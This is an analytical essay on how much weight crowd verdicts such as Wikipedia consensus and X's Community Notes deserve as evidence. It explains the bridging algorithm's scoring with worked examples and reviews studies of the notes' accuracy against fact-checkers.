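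On agreement, Goldman gives a formula for his point about gurus and their followers. Once X believes a claim, Y's agreement is further evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and Y's agreement adds no support for X's claim. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time in both cases. Corroboration of a Wikipedia article therefore has to come from people who could have caught its mistakes, such as reporters who interviewed the witnesses themselves.

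Credentials are less useful, because Wikipedia contributors can remain anonymous and, as Fallis (2008) observes in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, experts there rarely receive any deference for their expertise. The nearest equivalent is to appraise the procedure itself, for example by having specialists grade a sample of its verdicts.

The interests of the people who produce a verdict can affect it a lot. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Fallis describes Wikiscanner, a database that linked Wikipedia edits to the organisations whose internet addresses they came from, so that readers could see whether a company's staff had been editing the article about it. Goldman worries more about a bias that most of a field shares, because outsiders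 can hardly detect it. A shared bias is also the greater danger in a community of volunteers.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes check a record in a subject she doesn't understand, because a statement that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Many claims about events can also be checked later. For example, a note about an election result can be compared with the certified count a few weeks afterwards. Value judgements don't become checkable in this way, and Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's remark that we have no independent check for moral expertise.

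### The debate about trusting Wikipedia

In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, Magnus (2009) describes five ways people judge a claim they find online. They consider who is making it, whether the style suits the subject, whether the content is plausible, whether the source is correct on points they can check, and whether other sources agree. He argues that Wikipedia makes all five harder to use to some degree.

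Plausibility is a poor guide here because other people have already removed whatever looked implausible. Magnus imagines a filter that passes every true claim and catches 95% of false ones. If nine in ten of the original claims were false, 1,000 claims would leave 100 true ones and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of what remained would be false even though all of it looked plausible. The starting figure is deliberately pessimistic, but the point holds for milder ones. Checking a few facts also helps less than one would expect, because a reader who knows a little about black holes can test only the sentences that many other readers could also have tested and corrected, and cranks might have written the rest.

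Fallis is more optimistic. He points out that people trust a traditional encyclopedia because they trust the process behind it, usually without knowing who wrote the entry. Spelling and grammatical mistakes are not correlated with inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors correct them. Readers can also consult the edit history and the talk page, which printed encyclopedias don't offer. And he thinks Wikipedia should be compared with the websites people would use if it didn't exist. This last argument is weaker for a model that can read the article's sources instead.

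According to The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, Sanger objects that an article's quality will hover around the highest level its most persistent and aggressive followers permit. His alternative, Citizendium, gave subject experts the final say in their own areas.

If Sanger is right, reliability depends on who happens to be watching an article. Magnus also thinks it is a mistake to judge Wikipedia as a whole, and he doubts that judging it subject by subject is enough, since different people maintain the philosophy articles on phenomenology and on bioethics. Raz's argument requires a range of cases in which the authority is known to do better, and "Wikipedia articles" is far too broad a range.

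### Legitimacy and truth

An editor who loses a request for comment has a procedural reason to leave the agreed wording alone, even if she still thinks it false. She had her say under rules that applied to everyone, and the encyclopedia couldn't function if losing editors kept reverting the outcome. An epistemic reason, by contrast, would make the claim more likely to be true.

Two political philosophers have examined how these reasons are related in democracies. David Estlund argues that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure tends to be right more often than chance, in a way that people with any reasonable point of view can accept. He does not conclude that the outvoted minority should think they were wrong. A jury's verdict likewise binds people who believe, perhaps correctly, that the jury got it wrong. Fabienne Peter goes further in separating legitimacy from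 correctness. She argues that legitimacy depends on whether the deliberation was fair, including whether people could take part as equals in producing knowledge, and doesn't require a standard of correctness outside the procedure.

Neither view implies that a legitimate verdict is strong evidence. Estlund's condition implies that it carries some weight, but possibly very little. A procedure that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions beats chance, yet its verdict would raise a 50% belief only to 55%. Peter's account doesn't imply that a verdict carries any weight as evidence. The date of a photograph doesn't depend on how fairly people discussed it. Fairness may matter more when a community must choose a definition or describe a moral debate, since there may be no independent answer for the procedure to get wrong.

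Unlike the losing editor, a model took no part in the discussion and can't disrupt the article by giving a user a different answer. Respect for the procedure may be a reason for the model to report the outcome accurately, but it isn't a reason to believe the outcome.

### What is different about a language model

A model that learned from the community's sources can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a newspaper reports that a quotation is fabricated, and such reports have a likelihood ratio of 9. A model that has learned from the report moves from 50% to 90% confidence that the quotation is fabricated. If Wikipedia's editors then repeat the report without checking it, their verdict is a reflection in Goldman's sense, and the model should stay at 90%. Counting the report's ratio again would take it to nearly 99%. If the editors did some checking, and would endorse a correct report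 80% of the time and a mistaken one 40% of the time, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the model should move to about 95%.

To avoid double-counting, the model has to trace its own belief to a source, and it often can't. Fallis thinks readers can easily spot a website that has copied Wikipedia word for word. Magnus replies that an old copy may no longer match the current article, and that people also pass claims on in their own words. A model trained on hundreds of such copies and paraphrases may have no record of any of them. When it can't trace its belief, it should treat a matching verdict as weak confirmation.

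Shared sources also distort the model's estimate of how reliable the community is. If the model tests Wikipedia against facts it learned largely from Wikipedia, Wikipedia will pass easily. Lackey raises a similar objection to Zagzebski's other ground for accepting an authority, which is that the resulting beliefs will survive one's conscientious reflection. The teachings of a closed group survive its members' reflection because the group shaped how they reflect.

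Models' accuracy also varies unusually widely by topic. A model may be more accurate on chemistry than the volunteers who annotate a post about it, yet have no information about a fire that broke out this morning in a small town. Suppose a model is right on 95% of chemistry claims and 60% of claims about breaking local events, while the volunteers are right on 85% and 80%. If the two topics come up equally often, the volunteers are more accurate overall, at 82.5% against 77.5%. Always following them is still a mistake, because a model that kept its own answers on chemistry and took theirs on local events would reach 87.5%.

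This works only if the model can tell where it is reliable, and introspection is a poor way to find out. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, cite evidence that models overrate their first answers and then overreact to contradiction. A confident tone is also weak evidence of reliability. As DeVilling (2025) points out in *The Polite Liar*, a model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities and still state without qualification an answer it considers only 60% likely. Developers can learn more by testing a model, topic by topic, on claims that have since been settled, which gives it a record of its accuracy that few people have of their own. But the test claims must resemble the disputed ones, and the claims that get settled may well be easier.

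A model also can't show that it is a better judge than the volunteers by counting its disagreements with them. Elga imagines two friends, equally good judges, who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right, the disagreement itself would be evidence that she was the better judge, which he considers absurd. A model that recorded each conflict with the volunteers as probably their error would similarly conclude that it was the better judge without having checked any answers.

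Users may also be deferring to the model. Alnasser and colleagues report Hauswald's (2025) argument that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because the difference in knowledge, the opacity and the deference between users and AI resemble those found with human authorities. If users replace their own judgement with the model's, and the model replaces its own with the community's, the volunteers are the last to weigh the evidence.

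In an example from Lackey that fits this chain, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague reached that diagnosis. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis, which is correct. But the oncologist can't answer the patient's questions about the tests, so Lackey concludes that she shouldn't state the diagnosis flatly as an expert. A model that has adopted a verdict without its reasons can't explain it either, whereas one that has read the note's source can tell the user why the photograph must date from 2019.

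## How Community Notes turns ratings into a published note

A published note is good evidence only if the people who approved it would usually have rejected a false one, so it matters whose approval a note needs. Suppose a contributor on X drafts a note under the flood photograph, saying that the photograph dates from 2019 and linking to the news report. As Bertani and colleagues explain, she can write notes only because her earlier ratings of other people's notes tended to match the eventual outcome. Other contributors rate her draft "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the scoring program records as 1, 0.5 or 0.

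The draft starts with the status "needs more ratings". The program scores it once it has at least five ratings, excluding ratings from anyone who has rated fewer than ten notes. A high score changes the status to "currently rated helpful", and X then shows the note to everyone. A very low score changes it to "currently rated not helpful", and a score in between leaves the status unchanged. The program recalculates the score as more ratings arrive, so the status can change, although Lloyd and colleagues note that X locks it after a certain time.

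### From ratings to a score

Under Twitter's first rule, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which a large and like-minded group could achieve alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method that replaced it. They start from the fact that a rating depends on the rater's prior beliefs as well as on the note. People may approve a misleading note because it fits what they already think, or reject a well-sourced one because it sounds combative. The formula therefore splits each rating into parts:

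predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

The overall mean is how readily contributors in general approve notes. Leniency is how far one rater departs from that mean, so approval from someone who approves nearly everything adds little to a note's score. Each rater and each note also has a position, which is a positive or negative number. The model multiplies the rater's position by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Helpfulness is the approval of the note that the other terms cannot account for.

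The program works out raters' positions from their ratings alone, without being told who is on the left or the right. It places people who approve the same notes close together. Online shops and film services use much the same formula to recommend items near each customer's position. Community Notes instead uses the positions to discount approval that could be predicted from them, and decides what to publish mainly on how helpful raters find a note after that discount.

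To find all these numbers, the program starts from rough guesses and adjusts them step by step to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squares of the mean, leniencies and helpfulness values) + 0.03 × (sum of the squares of the positions)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalise large values (regularisation) to limit how much a handful of ratings can affect the estimates. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on positions, so the program explains ratings by people's positions where it can. *Birdwatch* explains that Twitter chose this because it considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

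Community Notes' basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness score exceeds 0.40 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The 2022 design had only the helpfulness condition, and it classified a note as "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or below.

### A worked example

Imagine that every rater sits at either +1 or −1, the overall mean is 0.3 and everyone's leniency is zero. Leave the penalties aside for the moment. If every rater in the +1 camp approves a note and every rater in the −1 camp rejects it, the formula fits their ratings exactly when

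1 = 0.3 + helpfulness + position

0 = 0.3 + helpfulness − position

Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.2, which makes the position 0.5, so the note fails both conditions. If both camps approve the note about the flood photograph, the left-hand side of each equation is 1. Its helpfulness is then 0.7 and its position is 0, so it easily passes both conditions.

Now suppose that eight of the ten raters belong to the +1 camp. The one-sided note has 80% approval, and a majority vote would publish it. Its score stays at 0.2, because the same two equations still match all ten ratings perfectly. Without the position term, the best estimate of its helpfulness would be the average rating minus the mean, or 0.5, and it would pass. (The old 84% rule would have stopped this note too, but not the same note with nine of the ten raters in the +1 camp.)

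In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.3, regardless of the size of each camp. Its position is half the difference between the two rates.

| Approval in the +1 camp | Approval in the −1 camp | Helpfulness | Position | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| 100% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| 100% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.25 | Yes |
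| 65% | 65% | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |

The average of the two camps' approval rates has to exceed 70%. A note that one camp approves unanimously therefore needs approval from more than 40% of the other camp, and a note that a modest majority of each camp approves can still fail.

The penalties matter most when one camp hasn't rated the note. If only +1 raters have rated it, and all approve, the equations require only that helpfulness and position add up to 0.7, so any split fits equally well. The split with the smallest penalty makes position five times as large as helpfulness, with helpfulness at about 0.12 and position at about 0.58. The note fails no matter how many more +1 raters approve it.

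Real raters are spread along the line, and the penalties pull those with few ratings towards zero. In the data behind *Two Fault Lines*, two distinct camps appear only among raters with at least 50 ratings. The busiest tenth of raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings, so they strongly influence where the line runs.

### Filters and later additions

The program scores the notes once, compares each rater's record with the provisional results, and drops anyone whose ratings matched them less than about two-thirds of the time. It then scores the notes again without those raters. According to the Community Notes documentation, the comparison generally includes only ratings made before the note received a status, so nobody can build a good record by copying a visible result. In 2022 a further filter dropped raters who had written too many unhelpful notes. Together, the two filters removed about half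 of the raters and half of the ratings.

A rater is "unreliable" here if their ratings tend to disagree with the algorithm's own results. The calculation includes no outside check on accuracy, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from one who was right about many notes when most others were wrong. Raters who pass the filter have equal influence, apart from the adjustment for their positions. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes adding a term for each rater's quality, which would give careful raters more weight and make manipulation harder.

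By mid-2026, X had supplemented the basic formula with separate models for particular topics and for groups of users defined by region, country or language. It also required notes to have a minimum surplus of favourable ratings and filtered them using the reasons raters tick to explain their ratings. The basic formula still predicts the outcome well. When *Two Fault Lines* estimated helpfulness from X's public ratings, a randomly chosen published note scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time, or 88% when the comparison included notes still waiting for more ratings.

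### Approval across a divide is not truth

The score estimates how much raters approve of a note after adjusting for their leniency and their side. The formula does not use the photograph or the news report. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines such systems by their aim to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". A system could achieve this aim and still publish some false notes.

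Twitter's own tests didn't measure truth directly either. Wojcik and colleagues showed users potentially misleading posts, adding the note for a randomly chosen group. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the new type of algorithm made readers 41% less likely to agree with the substance of the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was about 26% for the new algorithm, and 64% of users found its notes helpful. The researchers call such notes "objectively informative", but they measured persuasion. A false note that convinced its readers would have improved the figures just as much as a true one, so finding out how often published notes are accurate requires checking the notes themselves.

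Approval from both camps should indicate that a note is true when people in each camp can check it and their biases are opposed. Suppose 90% of one camp approves a false note that flatters it, but only 10% of the other does. The average is 50%, so the note fails in the simplified world above. Now suppose a true note embarrasses the first camp but links to a document anyone can open. Perhaps 60% of that camp will accept it, along with 95% of the other, so the average is 77.5% and the note passes. Such a note is particularly good evidence because many of the people who would have preferred it to be wrong approved it. Opposite biases don't protect against a mistake that both camps share, as in the peptic ulcer case.

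A true note can't be published if too many people in one camp would reject it whatever the evidence. In the simplified world, this happens whenever fewer than 40% of that camp are open to persuasion, even if the other camp is unanimous. Better sources or more raters wouldn't change the result. The publication rates in *Two Fault Lines* fit this pattern. X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, where few people side with the scammer, but only 6.7% of notes about immigration and 6.3% of notes about Israel and Gaza. These figures don't show how many of the unpublished notes were true, but they suggest that the absence of a note is much weaker evidence for a post about Gaza than for a post on a topic where false claims usually get one.

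True notes can also fail for reasons that have little to do with politics. Raters may find a note badly written or think the post didn't need one, so a rating of "not helpful" is poor evidence that the rater judged the note false.

### A second line of division

The formula models disagreement among raters along only one dimension. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second dimension hardly improved predictions on their dataset of about 124,000 usable ratings. They expected to add more dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but X's models still use one.

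*Two Fault Lines* tested this choice on 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, from X's public data of June 2026. It hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the formula with different numbers of lines, and measured how well each version predicted the hidden ratings. X replaced the June data before the full comparison was complete, so the main test used 55.7 million ratings from July. The typical prediction error fell from 0.3085 with one line to 0.2899 with two, but only to 0.2892 with three. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second line brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from the model's extra flexibility.

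They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second line. To check that this line didn't only reflect those two topics, the researchers estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine. The second line reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first line did. This is strong evidence of a second lasting difference between raters. The evidence that the difference is trust in institutions is weaker, because nobody asked the raters whom they trust. The second line in this test also matched the second line in the main analysis no more closely than it matched the first, and part of the difference may be regional or linguistic.

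A formula that places notes on a single line can miss a division that exists within both political camps. Suppose that half of each camp trusts health agencies, and that everyone who trusts them approves of a note citing one, while nobody else does. Approval is 50% in both camps, so the one-line formula gives the note a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0, as though it were a mediocre note that didn't divide people. A two-line formula also gives it a helpfulness of 0.2, but puts it at 0.5 on the second line, which reflects its unanimous support among people who trust health agencies.

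Real notes show a similar pattern. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it. The notes in the furthest fifth had low estimated helpfulness whether the researchers fitted one line or two, so to get them published X would have to change the rule as well as add a line to the formula. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule. Accepting agreement across either would be looser and would publish more notes about vaccines, but it would also admit notes that appeal only to people who already trust the source, or only to those who distrust it.

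### How the algorithm affects the people who rate

An algorithm that rewards agreement across camps may change how people rate. Twitter switched to the bridging algorithm at the end of February 2022. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after, using 8,805 scored notes in total. They fitted the same formula to both periods and built a network of which contributors tended to approve or reject each other's notes.

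Contributors were less clearly divided into two camps after the change. A score for how neatly the network splits into two groups that approve their own members and reject the others, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect split, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Meanwhile, the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. People rejected each other's notes more often, but those rejections followed the division between the camps less closely. Both changes were larger when the later network included only contributors who had also been active in the earlier period, so newcomers can't fully explain either change.

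The researchers suggest that rejections increased because contributors must match eventual outcomes before they can write notes. Spotting an obvious flaw is quicker than confirming that a source supports a note, so rejecting notes may be the easier way to build a good record. If that is right, it is a reason to be cautious about using the ratings as evidence. Contributors who want to match the outcome have to consider what other people will accept as well as whether the note is right, so there are fewer independent judgments than ratings.

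The study can't establish that the algorithm caused the changes. The number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813, and much else was changing on the platform. The study also found no clear improvement in the notes. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 randomly chosen notes, half from each period. Scores could range from −100 (all found the note unhelpful) to +100 (all found it helpful). The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, a difference chance could plausibly explain. The notes were sampled regardless of whether they had been published, so the study tested what people wrote, not whether the new algorithm chose better among their notes.

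### Meta's version

According to Lloyd and colleagues, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all say they build on X's algorithm, but none of them publishes its code or ratings. Like X, Meta counts a contributor's ratings only after she has submitted ten. It does not give a formula or thresholds.

Unlike X, Meta gives raters no middle option between "helpful" and "not helpful". Every note must include a link to a source. Some other rules resemble X's. The author of a post can ask for another review of a published note, and different contributors then rate it and can have it taken down. A published note's status also eventually locks, after two weeks in Meta's case. As of September 2026, Meta published notes only in the United States but was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries.

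The required link helps a model that can open it, but the lack of public ratings outweighs that benefit. Without the ratings, outsiders can't recompute a note's score, see how close it came to failing, or test whether Meta's raters are also divided along a second line. They can still check the published notes for accuracy, but a likelihood ratio measured on X may not apply to a note on Facebook.

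## How often crowd verdicts are right

In 2021, two research teams tested whether groups of ordinary Americans can judge news stories as well as professional fact-checkers, and they reached different conclusions. Neither team studied Community Notes, but the difference between their results helps explain which claims a crowd is likely to get right. Other researchers have since checked Community Notes directly.

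### Experiments with recruited crowds

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from Facebook, whose systems had picked them because they were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. The researchers paid 1,128 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Half also saw which website had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

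The team then compared the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups with the fact-checkers' average. When workers could see the publisher, the correlation was 0.58 for groups of eight and 0.66 for groups of 22. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, so the crowd seems to have done as well as a professional.

This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic, and so easier to match, than any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as closely as they agreed with each other, her ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average (0.62 divided by the square root of (1 + 2 × 0.62)/3). The crowd's result is still impressive, since its members spent an average of 36 seconds on each rating.

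Given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, groups of 26 workers rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74% to 78% for the others. Individual workers often misjudged articles even when their group did well.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, used newer and harder material. Every day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and those with no clear leaning. About 90 Americans and several professional fact-checkers read each full article and judged it within 72 hours of publication. The researchers collected 12,883 public ratings of 135 articles and treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct.

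*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that the most common answer in a randomly chosen or politically balanced crowd was correct less than 63% of the time. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the articles in that test.

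*A Modest Ox* suggests three reasons for the difference between the studies. All of Godel's articles came from sites known for false stories, whereas Allen's set included mainstream news, which people seem to judge more accurately. Many of Allen's articles were months or years old, so there had been time for the facts to come out. Godel's participants also read whole articles, which may give a dishonest writer more opportunity to persuade them.

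The age of the articles probably matters most for Community Notes, because contributors often have to judge a post within hours. A new story written to deceive also gives every reader the same misleading evidence. However, participants in these experiments had no notes to read or sources to follow. Allen and colleagues also assigned articles at random. They doubt that their results carry over to systems where people choose what to rate, because organised groups could attack those more easily.

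Later work has mostly supported the more favourable result. *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) reached the conclusion in its title after liberal and conservative raters judged 374 articles. In one version of the task, the raters first searched for evidence and linked to what they found. A review of the research, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), is also positive, although three of its four authors had worked on the original experiment.

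### Mistakes that political balance doesn't cancel

A crowd with equal numbers from each party can still be too trusting. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) analysed existing judgements by 200 American workers of 180 statements from US and Australian politics. On a scale from −1 (false) to +1 (true), the workers' ratings averaged 0.32 higher than those of professional fact-checkers. In a new experiment to test the findings, workers again overestimated how true statements were, and both overconfidence and liking for the speaker could distort their judgements.

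In the first set of data, workers tended to believe statements too readily, especially those from their own side. They judged their opponents' statements more accurately because hostility offset some of this credulity. Mixing the parties would cancel out the favouritism, but the crowd would still be too credulous. Contributors to Community Notes may instead be too sceptical, since many of them come to the site looking for mistakes.

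### Published notes about vaccines

The best-known check of the notes' accuracy appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, researchers randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Given the sample size, the true share of accurate notes could plausibly be from 94% to 99%.

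The sources were more mixed. The reviewers rated 49% of notes as citing highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% as citing moderately credible ones such as news stories and fact-checking sites, and 7% as citing blogs, tabloids and the like. A note can evidently be right even if its source is mediocre, so a model shouldn't dismiss a note just for linking to a newspaper.

But the 97% is the share of notes that were accurate, not the share of posts that were false. Suppose a post says that a man fell ill after his vaccination, and a note replies that serious side effects are rare. The note is accurate, and the post may be true too. A model can rely on what the note says about side effects without concluding that the man was never ill.

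The result may not apply to other topics either. About half of the sampled notes concerned side effects and over a third concerned conspiracy theories. There is a large medical literature on these subjects, and many of the false claims about them are old. Contributors have much less to consult when they try to correct a rumour about an explosion that happened the same morning.

### Agreement with professional fact-checks

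In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) compared notes from the first months of the Birdwatch pilot with professional verdicts. They used software and paid workers to match 2,208 tweets with fact-checks of the same claim. For 1,793 of these tweets, the fact-checkers had rated the claim broadly credible or not credible. The table shows how often most of the notes on a tweet, including notes that never reached the public, called it misleading.

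| Fact-checkers' rating | Notes: misleading | Notes: not misleading | Notes: tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The notes agreed with the fact-checkers on 1,492 tweets, or 83%, but calling every tweet misleading would have achieved 89%. Contributors called 93% of the "not credible" tweets misleading and 85% of the credible ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Once someone had chosen to write a note about a tweet, the note's label therefore added almost no information about the tweet's credibility.

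Some of these disagreements aren't mistakes by the contributors. Saeed and colleagues found that the most common cause was a tweet containing several claims, with the note and the fact-check addressing different ones. In one case, the fact-check examined whether a boy shot by Chicago police had been holding a gun, while the note was about whether the city's mayor had said so. Another fact-check confirmed that Joe Biden had said what a tweet attributed to him, while the note called the tweet misleading because he had been joking. Saeed and colleagues blame some of the other disagreements on politically biased contributors.

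The sample is lopsided partly because professional fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on false claims. Wack and Warren (2026) calculate in *Fact-check?* that only 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations rated a claim true. A crowd will score better against any such collection if it is suspicious, and the comparison will barely test whether it avoids flagging true posts.

### How strongly a published note counts against a post

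Estimating a likelihood ratio requires posts without notes as well as posts with them. Wack and Warren collected posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, about in January and February 2026, with questions such as "is this true?" Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these posts, judging 51.4% true. In X's data from October, 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false had a published note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true.

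If Grok was always right, false posts were about 4.4 times as likely as true ones to have a published note, and roughly four in five of the posts with one were false. Much of this difference comes from contributors' choice of posts. They wrote notes alleging that a post was misleading under 25.4% of the false posts and 10.0% of the true ones, a ratio of 2.5. The rating process also selects for accuracy, though less strongly than one might hope. Among posts with such notes, 27.5% of the false ones and 15.5% of the true ones ended up with a published note, which multiplied the ratio by a further 1.8.

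Grok's errors may make the ratio of 4.4 too low. If it mistakenly calls some false posts true, the notes on those posts will be counted as notes on true posts. Suppose Grok was wrong about a tenth of the posts in each group, and its mistakes were unrelated to which posts received notes. The real rates would then be about 7.7% for false posts and 0.9% for true ones, a ratio of about 8.

Perplexity, another AI system, disagreed with 15.8% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20.2% of its "false" ones in a sample of claims that Perplexity could resolve. If Perplexity was always right, the same calculation gives a ratio above 30. A fairly ordinary amount of doubt about Grok's verdicts therefore leaves it unclear whether a note is weak or strong evidence.

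The error could also be in the other direction if Grok and the contributors tend to make the same mistakes. Grok usually answered within about a minute, and the typical published note appeared about seven hours after the first question, so contributors could have read Grok's answer before writing or rating notes. Only 5.7% of the published notes were visible before anyone had asked Grok, so Grok can't have copied many of them.

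A model can learn more from reading a note than from knowing that a post has one. Among published notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4% were about framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail, and didn't dispute the main claim. A model that read these notes would have no reason to lower its confidence in that claim. Published notes can't raise its confidence by confirming a post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

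Posts that Grok judged false were more likely to have a published note in every topic Wack and Warren examined, including war, politics and health. But they searched for questions in English, and there is much less evidence about accuracy in other languages. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) compared about two million notes in 72 languages with professional debunkings, but they measured rhetoric rather than accuracy. On average, notes contained no more persuasion techniques than the professional texts. Raters marked down some techniques, such as appealing to patriotism and misrepresenting the post, but gave higher ratings to notes that oversimplified consequences.

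### Dependence on professional fact-checkers

Some contributors use work that professionals have already done. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined 664,000 English notes on posts that contributors considered misleading. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check, as did 7% of those rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were especially likely to cite fact-checkers. An earlier study put the overall figure at 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news.

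*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) extended the comparison to 671,358 notes in 79 languages. Of these notes, 3.2% linked to a member of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations. Among the 15 most common languages, the share ranged from 1.4% in Arabic to 11.2% in Italian. Outside English, nearly a third of the notes with such a link cited an organisation that publishes mainly in a language other than the note's.

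Raters usually preferred notes that cited fact-checkers. X published 12.7% of these notes, compared with 8.1% of the others. In Japanese, the rate was 25%, more than twice the rate for all Japanese notes. In Italian, however, X published 6.9% of notes citing fact-checkers, compared with 8.0% of all Italian notes.

The two teams describe similar figures very differently. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking, while Stewart and colleagues call the overall reliance minimal. Counting links can't settle the disagreement, because a contributor may find a court record through a fact-check and cite only the record, or may work out the answer herself and then add a link to a fact-check. Still, "heavily" is hard to justify when at least nine in ten published notes contain no link to a fact-check. Most notes do rely on other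 people's reporting in some form. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma, 2026) reports that contributors most often cite mainstream news and institutional sources.

This dependence makes agreement between notes and fact-checks less impressive. In about nine in ten of the matched cases in Saeed's study, the fact-check predated the tweet. Contributors could look up the answer in those cases, so agreement shows at most that they can find and apply an existing verdict. In 129 cases the note came first, and on average it appeared about ten times faster than the fact-check. Those cases would be a better test of what contributors can work out for themselves, but there are few of them.

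A note that repeats a fact-check can still be correct, but it adds little for a model that has already taken the fact-check into account. Notes based on separate sources provide stronger confirmation, though their contributors may have similar reading habits. *Trust the crowd* points to evidence that heavy users who read a wide range of sources do a disproportionate share of the fact-checking on X.

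Because contributors rely on fact-checks, the notes' accuracy could also change even if the algorithm stays the same. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024. Stewart and colleagues report that after it announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships, 30% of organisations expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close. If that happens, contributors will have fewer fact-checks to cite, and accuracy figures from before 2025 may be too optimistic for claims that are hard to investigate.

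### Experts as a yardstick

All these studies score the crowd against someone else's judgement. In Allen's study, the three fact-checkers all chose the same category for only 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. Wack and Warren cite a 2026 study in which three professionals rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time.

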